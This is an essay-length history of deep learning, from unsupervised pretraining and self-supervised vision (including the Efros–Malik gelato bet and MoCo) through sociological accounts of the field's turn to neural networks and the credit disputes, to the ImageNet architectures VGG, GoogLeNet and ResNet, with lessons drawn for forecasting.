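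The first layer's weights are then frozen, and its outputs become the data for a second machine, whose outputs can train a third. The 2006 network, a "deep belief network", had two layers of 500 units and a top layer of 2,000. Labels were used only to train the top layer. After a few hours of training per layer, the network misclassified 2.49% of the MNIST test digits. Fine-tuning all the layers together reduced this to 1.25% and brought the total training time to about a week. Among methods with no built-in knowledge of images, the best support vector machine misclassified 1.4% and ordinary neural networks about 1.5%. The network's lead over the support vector machine was only 15 digits in 10,000, which could be chance, and LeNet-5 was still more accurate.

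Hinton and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to prefer unlabeled data. MNIST's 60,000 labels contain only about 200,000 bits, far too few to determine the network's 1.7 million weights. An image takes many more bits to specify than its label does, so a network that models the images can learn more weights without overfitting. This does not show that the extra information helps with recognition, since much of it may describe texture and noise.

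### The case for depth

In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) argued that support vector machines could not lead to AI because they are shallow. A support vector machine usually compares its input with stored examples and adds up the weighted results, which is only two steps of computation.

Bengio and LeCun's clearest example is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A chain of logic gates can do this by updating a running answer with each new bit, which takes 19 gates for 20 bits. A two-layer circuit can instead check the string against a list of all the odd patterns, but that list has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 entries. They give a similar result for a common kind of support vector machine. They thought vision was like this too, because an object's position, angle and lighting can all vary at once, and each kind of variation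 multiplies the number of stored examples needed.

The parity function proves that some tasks need deep networks, but not that image recognition is one of them. AlexNet later gave more direct evidence, since removing any one of its middle layers made it less accurate.

Bengio and LeCun listed the ability to use large amounts of unlabeled data among the requirements for a learning method that could lead to AI. In their view, pretraining helped mostly by giving backpropagation a better starting point. If so, anything else that improved the starting point would make pretraining less valuable, and their chapter contained a hint of this. Convolutional networks of five to seven layers already trained well from random weights. A larger version of LeNet-5 misread 0.70% of digits without pretraining and 0.60% with it.

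### Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

Pretrained networks had their first large practical success in speech recognition. A typical speech recognizer divided a recording into short slices and used a statistical model, the Gaussian mixture, to score how well each slice fit each possible speech sound. A second model then found the most likely sequence. From 2009, several groups replaced the Gaussian mixture with a deep network that examined neighboring slices together. Four of them, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, pooled their results in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012).

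| Task | Hours of training speech | Error, Gaussian mixture | Error, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 (more for the mixture) | 16.0% | 12.3% |

On Switchboard, the network made a third fewer errors and matched the 18.6% error rate of an older type of system trained on nearly seven times as much speech. Hinton and colleagues correctly expected the gap between the two approaches to keep growing for some time, and neural networks took over speech recognition within a few years.

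Pretraining without labels contributed little, however. It accounted for less than 1 of the 8.9 points gained on Switchboard. On the Bing task, extra unlabeled speech raised the share of correct sentences from 69.6% to 69.8%, while the same amount of extra labeled speech raised it to 71.7%. The four groups concluded that most of the gain came from letting the network use neighboring slices and having it predict finer categories of sound. They still expected pretraining to be much more useful for languages with few labeled recordings.

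### Google's cat detector

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment with unlabeled images from this period. A network with a billion weights was trained to reconstruct frames from 10 million YouTube videos, one from each, with a penalty for using many features at a time. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

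One unit in the finished network responded strongly to cat faces. Used alone as a cat detector, it was right on 74.8% of test images, compared with 64.8% for answering "no cat" every time. Another unit detected human faces with 81.7% accuracy. When the researchers removed frames with faces from the training data, the best unit reached only 72.5%, so the network had learned about faces from seeing them. But the researchers needed labels to find these units. They tried every unit on labeled test images, at 20 thresholds each, and reported the best score.

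Le and colleagues then trained the network further on labeled ImageNet pictures in about 22,000 categories. It classified 15.8% of test images correctly, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. Without the unlabeled pretraining, it reached 13.6%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the large network and the labels.

### Features from ImageNet labels

A few months later, AlexNet seemed to show that pretraining was unnecessary. On a 2009 release of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, Google's pretrained network had classified 19.2% of images correctly. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 32.6% for a slightly deeper version of AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards using labels alone. Pretraining had given networks a good starting point and reduced overfitting. AlexNet instead used convolution, rectified linear units, dropout and over a million labels. Krizhevsky and colleagues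 wrote that they had left out unsupervised pretraining to simplify their experiments, and that they still expected it to help.

Most vision researchers instead began to reuse what networks had learned from ImageNet's labels. R-CNN, the object detector that ended the run of small gains on PASCAL VOC, started from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Girshick and colleagues then trained that network further on the much smaller PASCAL VOC dataset. This second stage, called fine-tuning, added 8 percentage points to R-CNN's score. Girshick and colleagues also pointed to DeCAF, a project by an overlapping group of researchers, which got excellent results on other recognition tasks using AlexNet's features without fine-tuning.

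*Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015) better isolates the value of the ImageNet labels. On PASCAL VOC 2007, R-CNN scored 54.2% with ImageNet pretraining, while a similar network trained only on PASCAL VOC images scored 40.7%.

### A bet over gelato

The vision researcher Alexei Efros was surprised that ImageNet training helped so much on PASCAL VOC, because the two sets of labels were so different. He wondered whether the labels mattered at all, or whether the network had simply benefited from seeing more pictures. On September 23, 2014, he bet Jitendra Malik, one of R-CNN's creators, a gelato with one scoop of chocolate and one of vanilla that within a year some method would match or beat R-CNN at detection on PASCAL VOC without pretraining on any extra human annotations, such as ImageNet labels. Efros (2023) reproduces the terms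 in *“The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!” (almost) 10 Years Later*.

Efros lost. His group's best attempt used self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the data itself. Doersch and colleagues cut two neighboring patches from a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. Someone who recognizes a cat's eye in one patch and an ear in the other can place them easily, so the researchers hoped the network would have to learn about objects.

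At first the network took a shortcut, using color fringes to work out where in the photograph each patch had been. These fringes appear because camera lenses focus colors slightly differently. After the researchers altered the colors to prevent this, the pretrained network scored 46.3% at detection. This closed a bit under half of the gap between the 40.7% scored without pretraining and R-CNN's 54.2%.

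Progress was slow over the next few years. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Goyal, 2019) cited the bet and said the hope behind it "remains unfulfilled". Later that year, *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, a method that closed the gap.

MoCo makes two randomly cropped and recolored versions of the same photograph and turns each into a list of 128 numbers. Training makes the two lists similar to each other and different from the lists for other photographs. If q is the list for one version, k₊ the list for the other, and kᵢ runs over k₊ and the lists for other photographs, the error is

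−log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

The product q·k measures how similar the lists q and k are. With τ set to 0.07, a list whose product with q is 0.1 higher counts about four times as much in the sum. The error is small only when q is much more similar to its true match than to any other list.

The task is more useful with many other photographs to compare, and MoCo used 65,536. Computing that many new lists at each step would take too much memory, so Kaiming He and colleagues reused lists from earlier steps. Old lists are comparable with new ones only if the network that makes them changes slowly. The researchers therefore made the stored lists with a second copy of the network, and moved its weights 0.1% of the way toward those of the first copy at each step. Training failed when they instead copied the first network's weights to the second at every step.

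| Pretraining without labels | Detection score | Same system with ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| Patch positions, 2015 | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| Patch positions, deeper network, 2017 | 66.8% | 74.2% |
| Grouping similar images, 2019 | 69.1% | 74.6% |
| MoCo, 2019 | 74.9% | 74.4% |

Efros was about four years too optimistic by the spirit of the bet. But the wording required only a score as good as R-CNN's 54.2%, and a network pretrained without labels had passed that by 2017, thanks to deeper networks and better detectors. On a literal reading, he was at most two years too optimistic.

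MoCo led by half a point on the usual measure and by 4.2 points on a stricter one that rewards more exact boxes. It did less well at classifying ImageNet photographs. A simple classifier using its features classified 60.6% of them correctly, or 71.1% after improvements a few months later, while the same network trained on labels reached about 76%. Pretraining on nearly a billion Instagram pictures, over 700 times as many as in the ImageNet contest, raised the detection score only slightly, from 74.9% to 75.6%.

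### Language models

In May 2015, while the bet was still open, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton reviewed deep learning in *Nature*. They acknowledged that learning from labels had overshadowed unsupervised learning, but expected unsupervised learning to become "far more important in the longer term". They argued that people and animals learn the structure of the world mostly by observing it.

Google's word2vec, from 2013, already learned features from text without labels. It gives each word a list of numbers and adjusts the lists so that a word's numbers help predict its neighbors. In "the cat drank the milk", for example, it learns to predict "cat" and "the" from "drank", so nobody has to label the text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", end up with similar numbers. Doersch and colleagues modeled their image-patch method on word2vec.

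Word2vec learned one list of numbers per word, whatever sentence the word appeared in. In 2018, two systems pretrained whole deep networks on unlabeled text. OpenAI's GPT learned to predict the next word, and Google's BERT learned to fill in words hidden within a passage. After fine-tuning on labeled examples, BERT scored 80.5% on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, 7.7 points above the previous best. Both systems broadly followed the 2006 method of training on unlabeled data first and labeled data second, but they trained all their layers together rather than one at a time. In 2020, GPT-3 could do many tasks without fine-tuning, given a few examples in its input.

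### Direction, date and field

The prediction was right about the direction of the field. The general AI models in use in late 2026 do most of their initial training by predicting text, and learn from people's examples and ratings mainly afterwards. This would have been hard to foresee from the results of 2012 to 2014, when labels accounted for most of the gains in speech and vision. The people who got it right relied on general arguments about the cost of labels and how little information they carry, but many of them also backed layer-by-layer pretraining, which soon fell out of use.

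Those arguments did not indicate when unlabeled data would take over. Researchers who expected it to do so waited twelve years for BERT, counting from 2006. The *Nature* forecast came true in language within about three years, but it gave no deadline, only "in the longer term". Efros's error can be measured because he specified a date and a test.

Most of the work described here was on images, but learning without labels succeeded first in language. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that this is because text is already divided into words, while images are continuous and not designed for communication. Doersch and colleagues had argued in 2015 that predicting pixels is much harder than predicting words, because very different sets of pixels can show the same object.

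In 2023, label-free learning still worked less well for images than for text. The leading method, which fills in hidden parts of an image, did not seem to Efros to improve much with scale. He and his colleagues had borrowed the approach of language models, training a network on 1.68 billion images to predict the next piece of a visual sequence. He thought this work was only beginning. Meanwhile, general models were learning what pictures show largely from images paired with text from the web. People wrote that text, though not to train a classifier, so whether such models learn "without labels" depends on what one counts as a label.

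## How historians and sociologists explain the turn to deep learning

A contest with labeled photographs won people over to neural networks, though researchers in the field had expected unlabeled data to do it. Historians and sociologists disagree about why the change came when it did and why it went so far. Their disagreement matters for forecasting because someone who attributes the change to cheap computing will watch for different signs than someone who attributes it to the field's rules.

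### Networks, data and chips

The most common explanation is that neural networks, big data and GPU computing came together. Fei-Fei Li described it this way at the Computer History Museum in 2024. Hsu gives the same account and adds that each had been a niche development that needed the others.

Graphics chips looked no more promising than neural networks. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for work other than graphics. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, according to Understanding AI. Hinton's group used CUDA to train a speech recognition network in 2009, and Hinton afterward told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free card, but the company refused.

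The years before AlexNet offer a rough test of whether its success required a large dataset, neural networks and GPUs together. Methods without neural networks made only small gains on ImageNet in 2010 and 2011. DanNet ran neural networks on GPUs and won contests, but it used smaller datasets and did not persuade the field to adopt neural networks. The case that GPUs were necessary is the weakest of the three, since Google trained its billion-weight "cat detector" network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, though GPUs let two graduate students do work that otherwise required a company's budget.

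On this view, progress depends on whichever ingredient is scarcest. A forecaster in late 2011 could have seen that all three were available and predicted a jump, but not its size. That forecaster would now expect progress to continue while data and computing power keep growing, and to slow when either runs short. But the availability of all three ingredients does not explain why nearly everyone adopted the same method, since researchers could have used the new data and chips for other methods.

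### Benchmarks as an institution

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that changes in how AI research was judged prepared the field for a takeover by deep learning. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 published at 14 leading venues from 1993 to 2018. They divide the field's history into three eras.

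In the first period, from the 1950s to 1987, the US military's research agency, DARPA, gave a few elite laboratories large grants with little oversight. Researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and had no common way to compare their programs. Some DARPA managers did not understand the work they were funding and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers looked at meetings.

The second era began after expert systems disappointed their investors and funding collapsed. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed to spend it through a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before, the most accurate would win the grant, and all would have to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system that used hand-written rules, and the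 company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly in 1987 and easily the next year, when five more teams took part.

Contests of this kind spread to other parts of AI, and benchmark accuracy became the main measure of success, though not yet the only one. Reviewers also considered how many examples a method needed, and the theories of the time favored simple models. Several families of methods therefore coexisted, each with its own strengths.

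The third era began in 2012. Neural networks gained far more than their rivals from larger datasets and GPUs, so they became more accurate than them. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while the number on other methods stayed flat. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. The safest way to publish was to slightly improve the best existing network. Power also moved to the companies that owned the data and computers. The US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

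The history of the contests is persuasive, but the paper counts show less than the word "monoculture" implies. Koch and Peterson acknowledge in a footnote that work on other methods did not shrink but became a smaller share of a growing field. The counts also cannot show how many of the new deep learning papers came from researchers who switched methods rather than from newcomers. Koch and Peterson say that no major intellectual advance lay behind the takeover, yet they describe two later inventions as transformative: pretraining on text, and the transformer, a 2017 network design that relates every word in a passage to every other. A later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more weight on how benchmarks and large networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks favored large networks, which are so hard to understand that researchers had little else to judge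 them by.

Koch and Peterson say the narrow approach has created problems with explainability, privacy and energy use, but they acknowledge that it has brought the field closer to its original goal of general AI. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also accepts the ethical case against benchmarks but calls their success in driving progress undeniable.

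If Koch and Peterson are right, a forecaster should expect fast progress on tasks that have a clear score and a market, slower progress elsewhere, and few other approaches to turn to if making models larger stops improving them. One of their interviewees, the AI researcher François Chollet, thought that point was near. He said that training runs costing $100 million had produced models "maybe 2X better" than those costing $1 million, and that $10 billion might buy another 20%. He did not say how to measure "better", but models improved much more between 2024 and late 2026 than one would expect from his estimate, partly through new training methods.

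Their history ends in 2021, and benchmarks have changed since. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that AI companies highlight when they release models. Many are presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics, and the study concludes that they work more as flexible marketing stories than as standard measurements. Companies can choose which scores to publish after seeing the results, whereas DARPA chose the test before it knew who would win, so the companies' scores are a worse basis for a forecast.

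### Whether the standards changed

In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020), the philosopher Ravit Dotan and the computer scientist Smitha Milli ask why the 2012 ImageNet result convinced people when DanNet's four wins had not. They answer that researchers who favor a type of model also tend to favor the tests that suit it.

Dotan and Milli imagine two models. Model A is more accurate when data is scarce, and model B when data is plentiful. Neither is better in general, so whoever decides how much data to test them on also decides the winner. Neural networks are like model B in that they outperform their rivals when data and computing power are plentiful. In Dotan and Milli's view, researchers who accepted ImageNet as the decisive test also accepted that progress means accuracy with as much data and computing power as one can get. The choice then reinforced itself,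 because Google and Facebook wrote free software for building neural networks and chip makers designed hardware for them, which made new networks easier to build than rival models.

The choice of deep learning also favored rich companies over universities, the collection of personal data over privacy, and accuracy over saving energy. Someone who cared more about universities, privacy or energy use could reasonably have preferred another method.

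Dotan and Milli are right that one contest cannot prove a method superior at everything, but their account fits the years after 2012 better than the contest itself. Li did not design ImageNet to favor neural networks, and accuracy had been the usual measure since the speech contests of the 1980s. Deep networks also won on small datasets, such as the 24 hours of speech used for Microsoft's voice search. Dotan and Milli wrote that deep learning did less well at causal, logical and probabilistic reasoning, so it was puzzling that one vision contest had raised such broad hopes. Those hopes were largely justified, since by late 2026 deep learning systems were solving research problems in mathematics.

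Their argument still gives forecasters a reason to ask what researchers in a field have chosen to measure. Methods that need little data or power may look weak because few people work on them, and expensive electricity or strict privacy laws could change that.

### The return of an excluded school

In *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), the French sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières treat the same events as the end of a long feud between two schools of AI. The symbolic school held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by explicit rules, while the connectionist school held that intelligent behavior emerges from many simple connected units, as in a neural network.

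From 1964 to 1974, the symbolic school's small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the funding for AI research from DARPA and the US Air Force. In 1969, two members of the school, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published a book proving that a network with a single layer of trained weights cannot solve even the two-bit case of the parity problem. Networks with hidden layers can, but the book helped end most funding for neural networks.

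Cardon and colleagues support this story with citation data. They collected 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence, took the 100 most cited authors and linked those often cited in the same papers. The authors fell into two clusters, with Minsky and Simon in one and Hinton and LeCun in the other. They also compared citations to 65,522 publications on symbolic methods and 106,278 on connectionist ones. The symbolic school led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and the connectionists clearly led from the mid-1990s.

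That date is hard to reconcile with the account by Cardon and colleagues, who put the connectionists' worst years between 1995 and 2007, when conferences refused their papers and their only steady support came from a Canadian research institute. The mismatch probably arises because the search covered all of science, including engineers who used small neural networks as a tool, and compared neural networks only with symbolic AI. By then the main rival to neural networks at machine learning conferences was the support vector machine, which belongs to neither group. The citation data are good evidence of a long division in AI, but they do not show that the symbolic school was still holding neural networks back in the 2000s.

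For those years, the sociologists rely on published recollections and interviews with three unnamed French researchers. One recalls that nobody in his laboratory wanted to have lunch with LeCun when he visited. Another says that reviewers always objected that neural networks "aren't convex", meaning that training could get stuck in a local minimum. In 2007, after the NIPS conference refused their papers, Hinton, LeCun and their allies held their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel. LeCun told the audience that the field was suffering from "convexitis". These recollections are not always exact. The researcher who describes AlexNet's debut in Florence gives it 100 million weights instead of 60 million.

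Cardon and colleagues argue that the connectionists won by changing what counted as a good answer. They offered accurate predictions on large, messy real-world datasets instead of the mathematical guarantees their critics wanted. The work still required human judgment, but for labeling data and choosing the number and arrangement of layers rather than for designing features.

A forecaster who accepts this history should hesitate to dismiss any school, including the symbolic one. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2017 and 2018 that neural networks generalize badly beyond their training examples and need to be combined with symbolic methods. He was partly right, since the leading models of late 2026 are still neural networks but often write and run programs or use proof-checking software. The hand-built knowledge that symbolic researchers once put into their systems has not returned widely.

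### Who changed direction

If defenders of the older methods resisted deep learning, their careers should show signs of it. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) studied 5,359 people who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and followed their papers at both conferences until 2022.

For each year, Bao and colleagues measured how closely a person's new papers resembled that person's earlier ones. They used a language model trained on scientific papers to turn titles and abstracts into lists of numbers, and the similarity of the lists gave a persistence score from 0 to 100. Most people had more old papers than new ones, which would have distorted the comparison, so the researchers drew a random sample of the old papers to match the number of new ones, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the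 results. The typical score was about 41.

They then compared each person's more persistent years with their less persistent ones, adjusting for the calendar year, the person's results the year before, and the number, standing and familiarity of coauthors. Researchers needed papers from at least two years to receive a score, so the main citation analysis included only 2,739 of them, about half.

After AlexNet, a persistence score 10 points higher was associated with 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. Citation rank compares a paper with others from the same conference and year. In the earlier decade, persistence had no clear relation to citations. The citation gap was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and reached 2.8 points by 2022.

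Prolific researchers changed least, and each extra paper published the year before was associated with a persistence score about 3 points higher. People in larger teams, or with coauthors they had often worked with, also changed less. Bao and colleagues' claim that previously successful scientists adapted more slowly is true mainly of those who published a lot. Being highly cited made little difference, since moving from the bottom of the citation ranking to the top was associated with a rise of only 1.5 points. Citation rank also didn't clearly fall with age, as it would have if the change had simply favored the young.

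Persistence was not necessarily a mistake, because even after 2012 more persistent researchers had more total influence, measured crudely as their number of papers multiplied by their citation rank. Most researchers compromised, and about 60% of the yearly scores after 2012 fell between 25 and 50.

All of these results are correlations. Because the main analysis compares people with themselves, fixed differences such as talent cannot explain them. Something that changed along with a person's research topics still could, such as a new job or a loss of interest. Bao and colleagues checked several other possibilities:

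- **Fashion.** Papers on unfashionable topics attract fewer citations whoever writes them. Ranking papers only against others on the same topic reduced the citation gap by about a fifth.
- **Dropouts.** The number of researchers with a score fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Those who left were mostly junior, with few papers. Adding them back at their earlier level made the gap slightly larger.
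- **Differences before 2013.** The team matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. The more persistent of each pair went on to publish 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only about one point lower, which could be chance.

The link with citations is also weak for any individual, since the full model explains about 3% of the variation in citation rank. The people who moved furthest may have been those with the most to gain, so the study cannot show what would have happened to those who stayed if they had moved.

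The score also measures how closely researchers kept to their own past work, which is different from resistance to deep learning. Someone who already worked on neural networks in 2005 and continued would score high, while someone who moved from one statistical method to another would score low. The study therefore supports only part of the claim that established researchers stubbornly resisted deep learning. It found that continuing with earlier work gradually became less rewarding in citations, and that the busiest researchers were the least likely to stop.

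The delay may be the most useful finding for forecasters. For three years after AlexNet, researchers who stuck to their earlier work had no visible loss of citations, so anyone who waited for citations to confirm the change would have recognized it late. If researchers' opinions change as slowly as their topics, the most productive experts in an established method are poor guides to what might replace it.

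### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training computers by trial and reward, thinks the turn to deep learning was one example of a pattern at least as old as computer chess. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He gives four cases:

| Field | Human knowledge | What won |
|---|---|---|
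| Chess | Programs based on how people understand the game | Massive search, in 1997 |
| Go | Special features of the game, to avoid search | Search, and learning by self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech | Knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning |
| Vision | Edges, simple shapes and SIFT features | Deep convolutional networks |

Sutton argues that a researcher who adds human knowledge to a system gets a quick improvement and the satisfaction of seeing the idea work. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly more time than a typical project takes, a method that can use the extra power overtakes the hand-built one. He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem able to use unlimited computing.

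The essay is short and does not weigh evidence against the pattern. Sutton picked his cases after the results were known, and did not count general methods that used a lot of computing and failed. He dates the victory of statistics in speech recognition to a DARPA competition in the 1970s, while Koch and Peterson, who interviewed people involved, date it to 1987 and 1988. Vision also fits the pattern less clearly than the table suggests. Convolutional networks won with a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears, while support vector machines, which assumed nothing about images, lost. Being general was not enough for a method to win. It had to keep improving with more data and computing, and in 2005 few people could tell which method would.

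Sutton's lesson has held up well as a forecast since 2019. Language models became far more capable as companies trained larger ones on more text. In 2020, transformers began to match convolutional networks in vision, even though they assume less about images. But Sutton gave no dates, and "in the long run" could mean two years or twenty. His rule is more useful for choosing between two approaches than for predicting when either will reach a given level of performance.

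Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, warned in 2024 against letting the lessons of AlexNet "harden into dogma". Hinton, Li and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had succeeded by ignoring the conventional wisdom, and by 2024 the conventional wisdom was to build larger models. Lee saw "at least a chance" that this would stop working within a few years, in which case the field would need new nonconformists. Progress had not stalled by late 2026, but a forecast of "at least a chance" is compatible with almost any outcome. A reader of the article commented that the skeptics had been right about each of AlexNet's ingredients, and that only the combination worked.

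### Prizes and the dispute over credit

Two major prizes have made the turn to deep learning a story about a few determined people. In March 2019, the Association for Computing Machinery named Bengio, Hinton and LeCun the winners of the 2018 Turing Award under the headline "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution" (ACM, 2019). Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, a profile of the three, opens in 1972, when Hinton was a graduate student and neural networks were in disrepute. In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, who had published an influential network model of memory in 1982.

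Schmidhuber has objected for years that this story leaves out the people who had the ideas first. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, he complains that the 2015 *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton cites their own work heavily and never mentions Alexey Ivakhnenko, whose learning methods for deep networks date from the 1960s. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, he credits Shun-ichi Amari with training deep networks by small corrections in 1967 and with publishing in 1972 a learning version of what is now called the Hopfield network. He also credits Fukushima with the convolutional design of 1979. After the Nobel, he called it a prize "for plagiarism" in a 2025 post to the discussion *IAIFI Research Panel*.

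Another critic, Stephen Grossberg, has modeled the brain mathematically since 1957. His *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* lists Amari, Paul Werbos (1974) and others as developers of backpropagation before Hinton. Grossberg (2024) also reproduces an email from the neuroscientist Sara Solla defending Hopfield, along with his reply. Solla wrote that Grossberg had been complaining about credit since the 1980s and was ignoring Hopfield's 1982 paper, which had 27,946 citations. That count shows the paper was influential but doesn't establish that it was first.

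The critics have a strong case on dates. Cardon and colleagues also note that others formulated backpropagation before 1986, including Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. Dates alone don't prove plagiarism, because people often reinvent methods without knowing of earlier work. Schmidhuber acknowledges in his post that the original omissions may have been unintentional.

The Turing Award citation praises breakthroughs that made deep networks a critical part of computing, which is compatible with someone else having invented them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) credits Hopfield and Hinton with "foundational discoveries and inventions", which is open to dispute over who came first. Neither prize went to Li, to Nvidia's engineers or to the students who built AlexNet. Hinton joked to Hsu's museum that Sutskever had the idea and Krizhevsky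 made it work, "and I got the Nobel Prize."

Backing stubborn outsiders, as the prize version of the story suggests, is a poor strategy for a forecaster, because nobody gives prizes to people who spent forty years on a method that never worked, and there is no count of how many there were. Schmidhuber's dates are more useful. If they are right, AlexNet relied on a 45-year-old way of training deep networks, 43-year-old units and a 33-year-old convolutional design. It is therefore hard to predict from an invention's date when it will matter, and the main ideas behind the next large advance may already be published but need cheaper computing or more data.

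## Image classifiers pass a human score, and the radiology forecast

After AlexNet, the winner's top-5 error in the ImageNet contest kept falling, from 16.4% in 2012 to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015. The last winner, described in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), had an error of 2.25%. In early 2015 a network achieved a lower error than the 5.1% of a trained person, and the result became a standard example of "superhuman" AI. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists.

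The later results make AlexNet look more like the first year of a faster trend than a single leap, though nobody could have known this from one year's data. The winning error fell by 0.65 halvings in AlexNet's year and by an average of 0.73 halvings a year over the next three. A forecaster who assumed that the error would keep falling by 0.65 halvings a year would have predicted 4.2% for 2015 and 1.7% for 2017, both fairly close to the actual results. Assuming the same yearly drop in percentage points instead would have given an error below zero by 2014.

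### VGG and GoogLeNet

The 2013 winner, the start-up Clarifai, averaged several large convolutional networks. The top two entries of 2014 had many more layers than AlexNet's eight.

VGG, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, came second with an error of 7.3%. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) increased the number of layers from 11 to 19 while keeping the rest of the design fixed. The extra layers were practical because the filters cover only 3 by 3 pixels. Two such layers stacked together respond to a 5-by-5 area of the image, and three respond to a 7-by-7 area. If each layer has C filters and receives C numbers per position, three layers have 3 × 3² × C² = 27C² weights, while one layer of 7-by-7 filters has 49C². With 256 filters, that is 1.8 million weights instead of 3.2 million. The three layers also apply the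 rectified linear function three times instead of once, so they can compute more complicated features.

The VGG networks' error stopped falling at 19 layers. The largest network had 144 million weights, and training one network took two to three weeks on four graphics cards.

Google's winning network, GoogLeNet, had 22 layers and was named in honor of LeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it from "Inception modules", which apply filters of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 pixels side by side and join the results. Large filters need many weights when each position holds many numbers, so the module first reduces how many numbers there are. In the first module, each position holds 192 numbers, so applying 32 filters of 5 by 5 directly would take 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. GoogLeNet first reduces the 192 numbers to 16, which takes 192 × 16 = 3,072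 weights, and then needs only 5 × 5 × 16 × 32 = 12,800 for the large filters. The total is 15,872 weights, about a tenth as many.

GoogLeNet also dropped the huge fully connected layers that held most of AlexNet's weights. Szegedy and colleagues say it has 12 times fewer weights than AlexNet, but the weights listed in their table add up to 6.8 million, or nine times fewer.

"Going Deeper with Convolutions", the paper that introduced GoogLeNet, argued that most recent progress in vision came from new ideas, not just from better hardware, more data and larger models. GoogLeNet supports this claim, since it used no new data and was far smaller than AlexNet. But VGG, a simple design with about 21 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, came within 0.7 percentage points of its error rate. In 2014, a clever design and a large, simple one worked almost equally well, though the clever design needed much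 less computation.

### ResNet and the degradation problem

Adding still more layers to an ordinary network made it worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), from Microsoft Research, compared two "plain" networks. The 18-layer network's first guess was wrong 27.9% of the time, and the 34-layer network's 28.5%. The deeper network also did worse on the training images, so overfitting cannot explain the difference. The paper calls this loss of accuracy with depth the degradation problem.

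The result is odd because a deeper network can do anything a shallower one can. If 18 of its layers copied the shallower network and the other 16 passed on their input unchanged, the two networks would give the same answers. So a solution at least as good exists, but training fails to find it. He and colleagues suspected that stacked layers have trouble learning to pass on their input unchanged.

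Their remedy was a shortcut around every two or three layers, which adds the input of those layers to their output:

output = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute from it. Suppose x is the pair of numbers (2, 5) and the most useful output would be (2.1, 5). Plain layers have to produce both numbers, while layers with a shortcut only have to produce the difference, or "residual", of (0.1, 0). If the best output is x itself, training only has to push F(x) toward zero. The shortcut has no weights and adds almost no computation.

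With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's first guess was wrong 25.0% of the time, against 27.9% for 18 layers, so adding layers helped again. The researchers then built a 152-layer network, ResNet-152, which needs 11.3 billion multiplications and additions per image, compared with 19.6 billion for the 19-layer VGG. On its own, ResNet-152 had a top-5 error of 4.49% on validation images. An average of six networks of different depths won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%.

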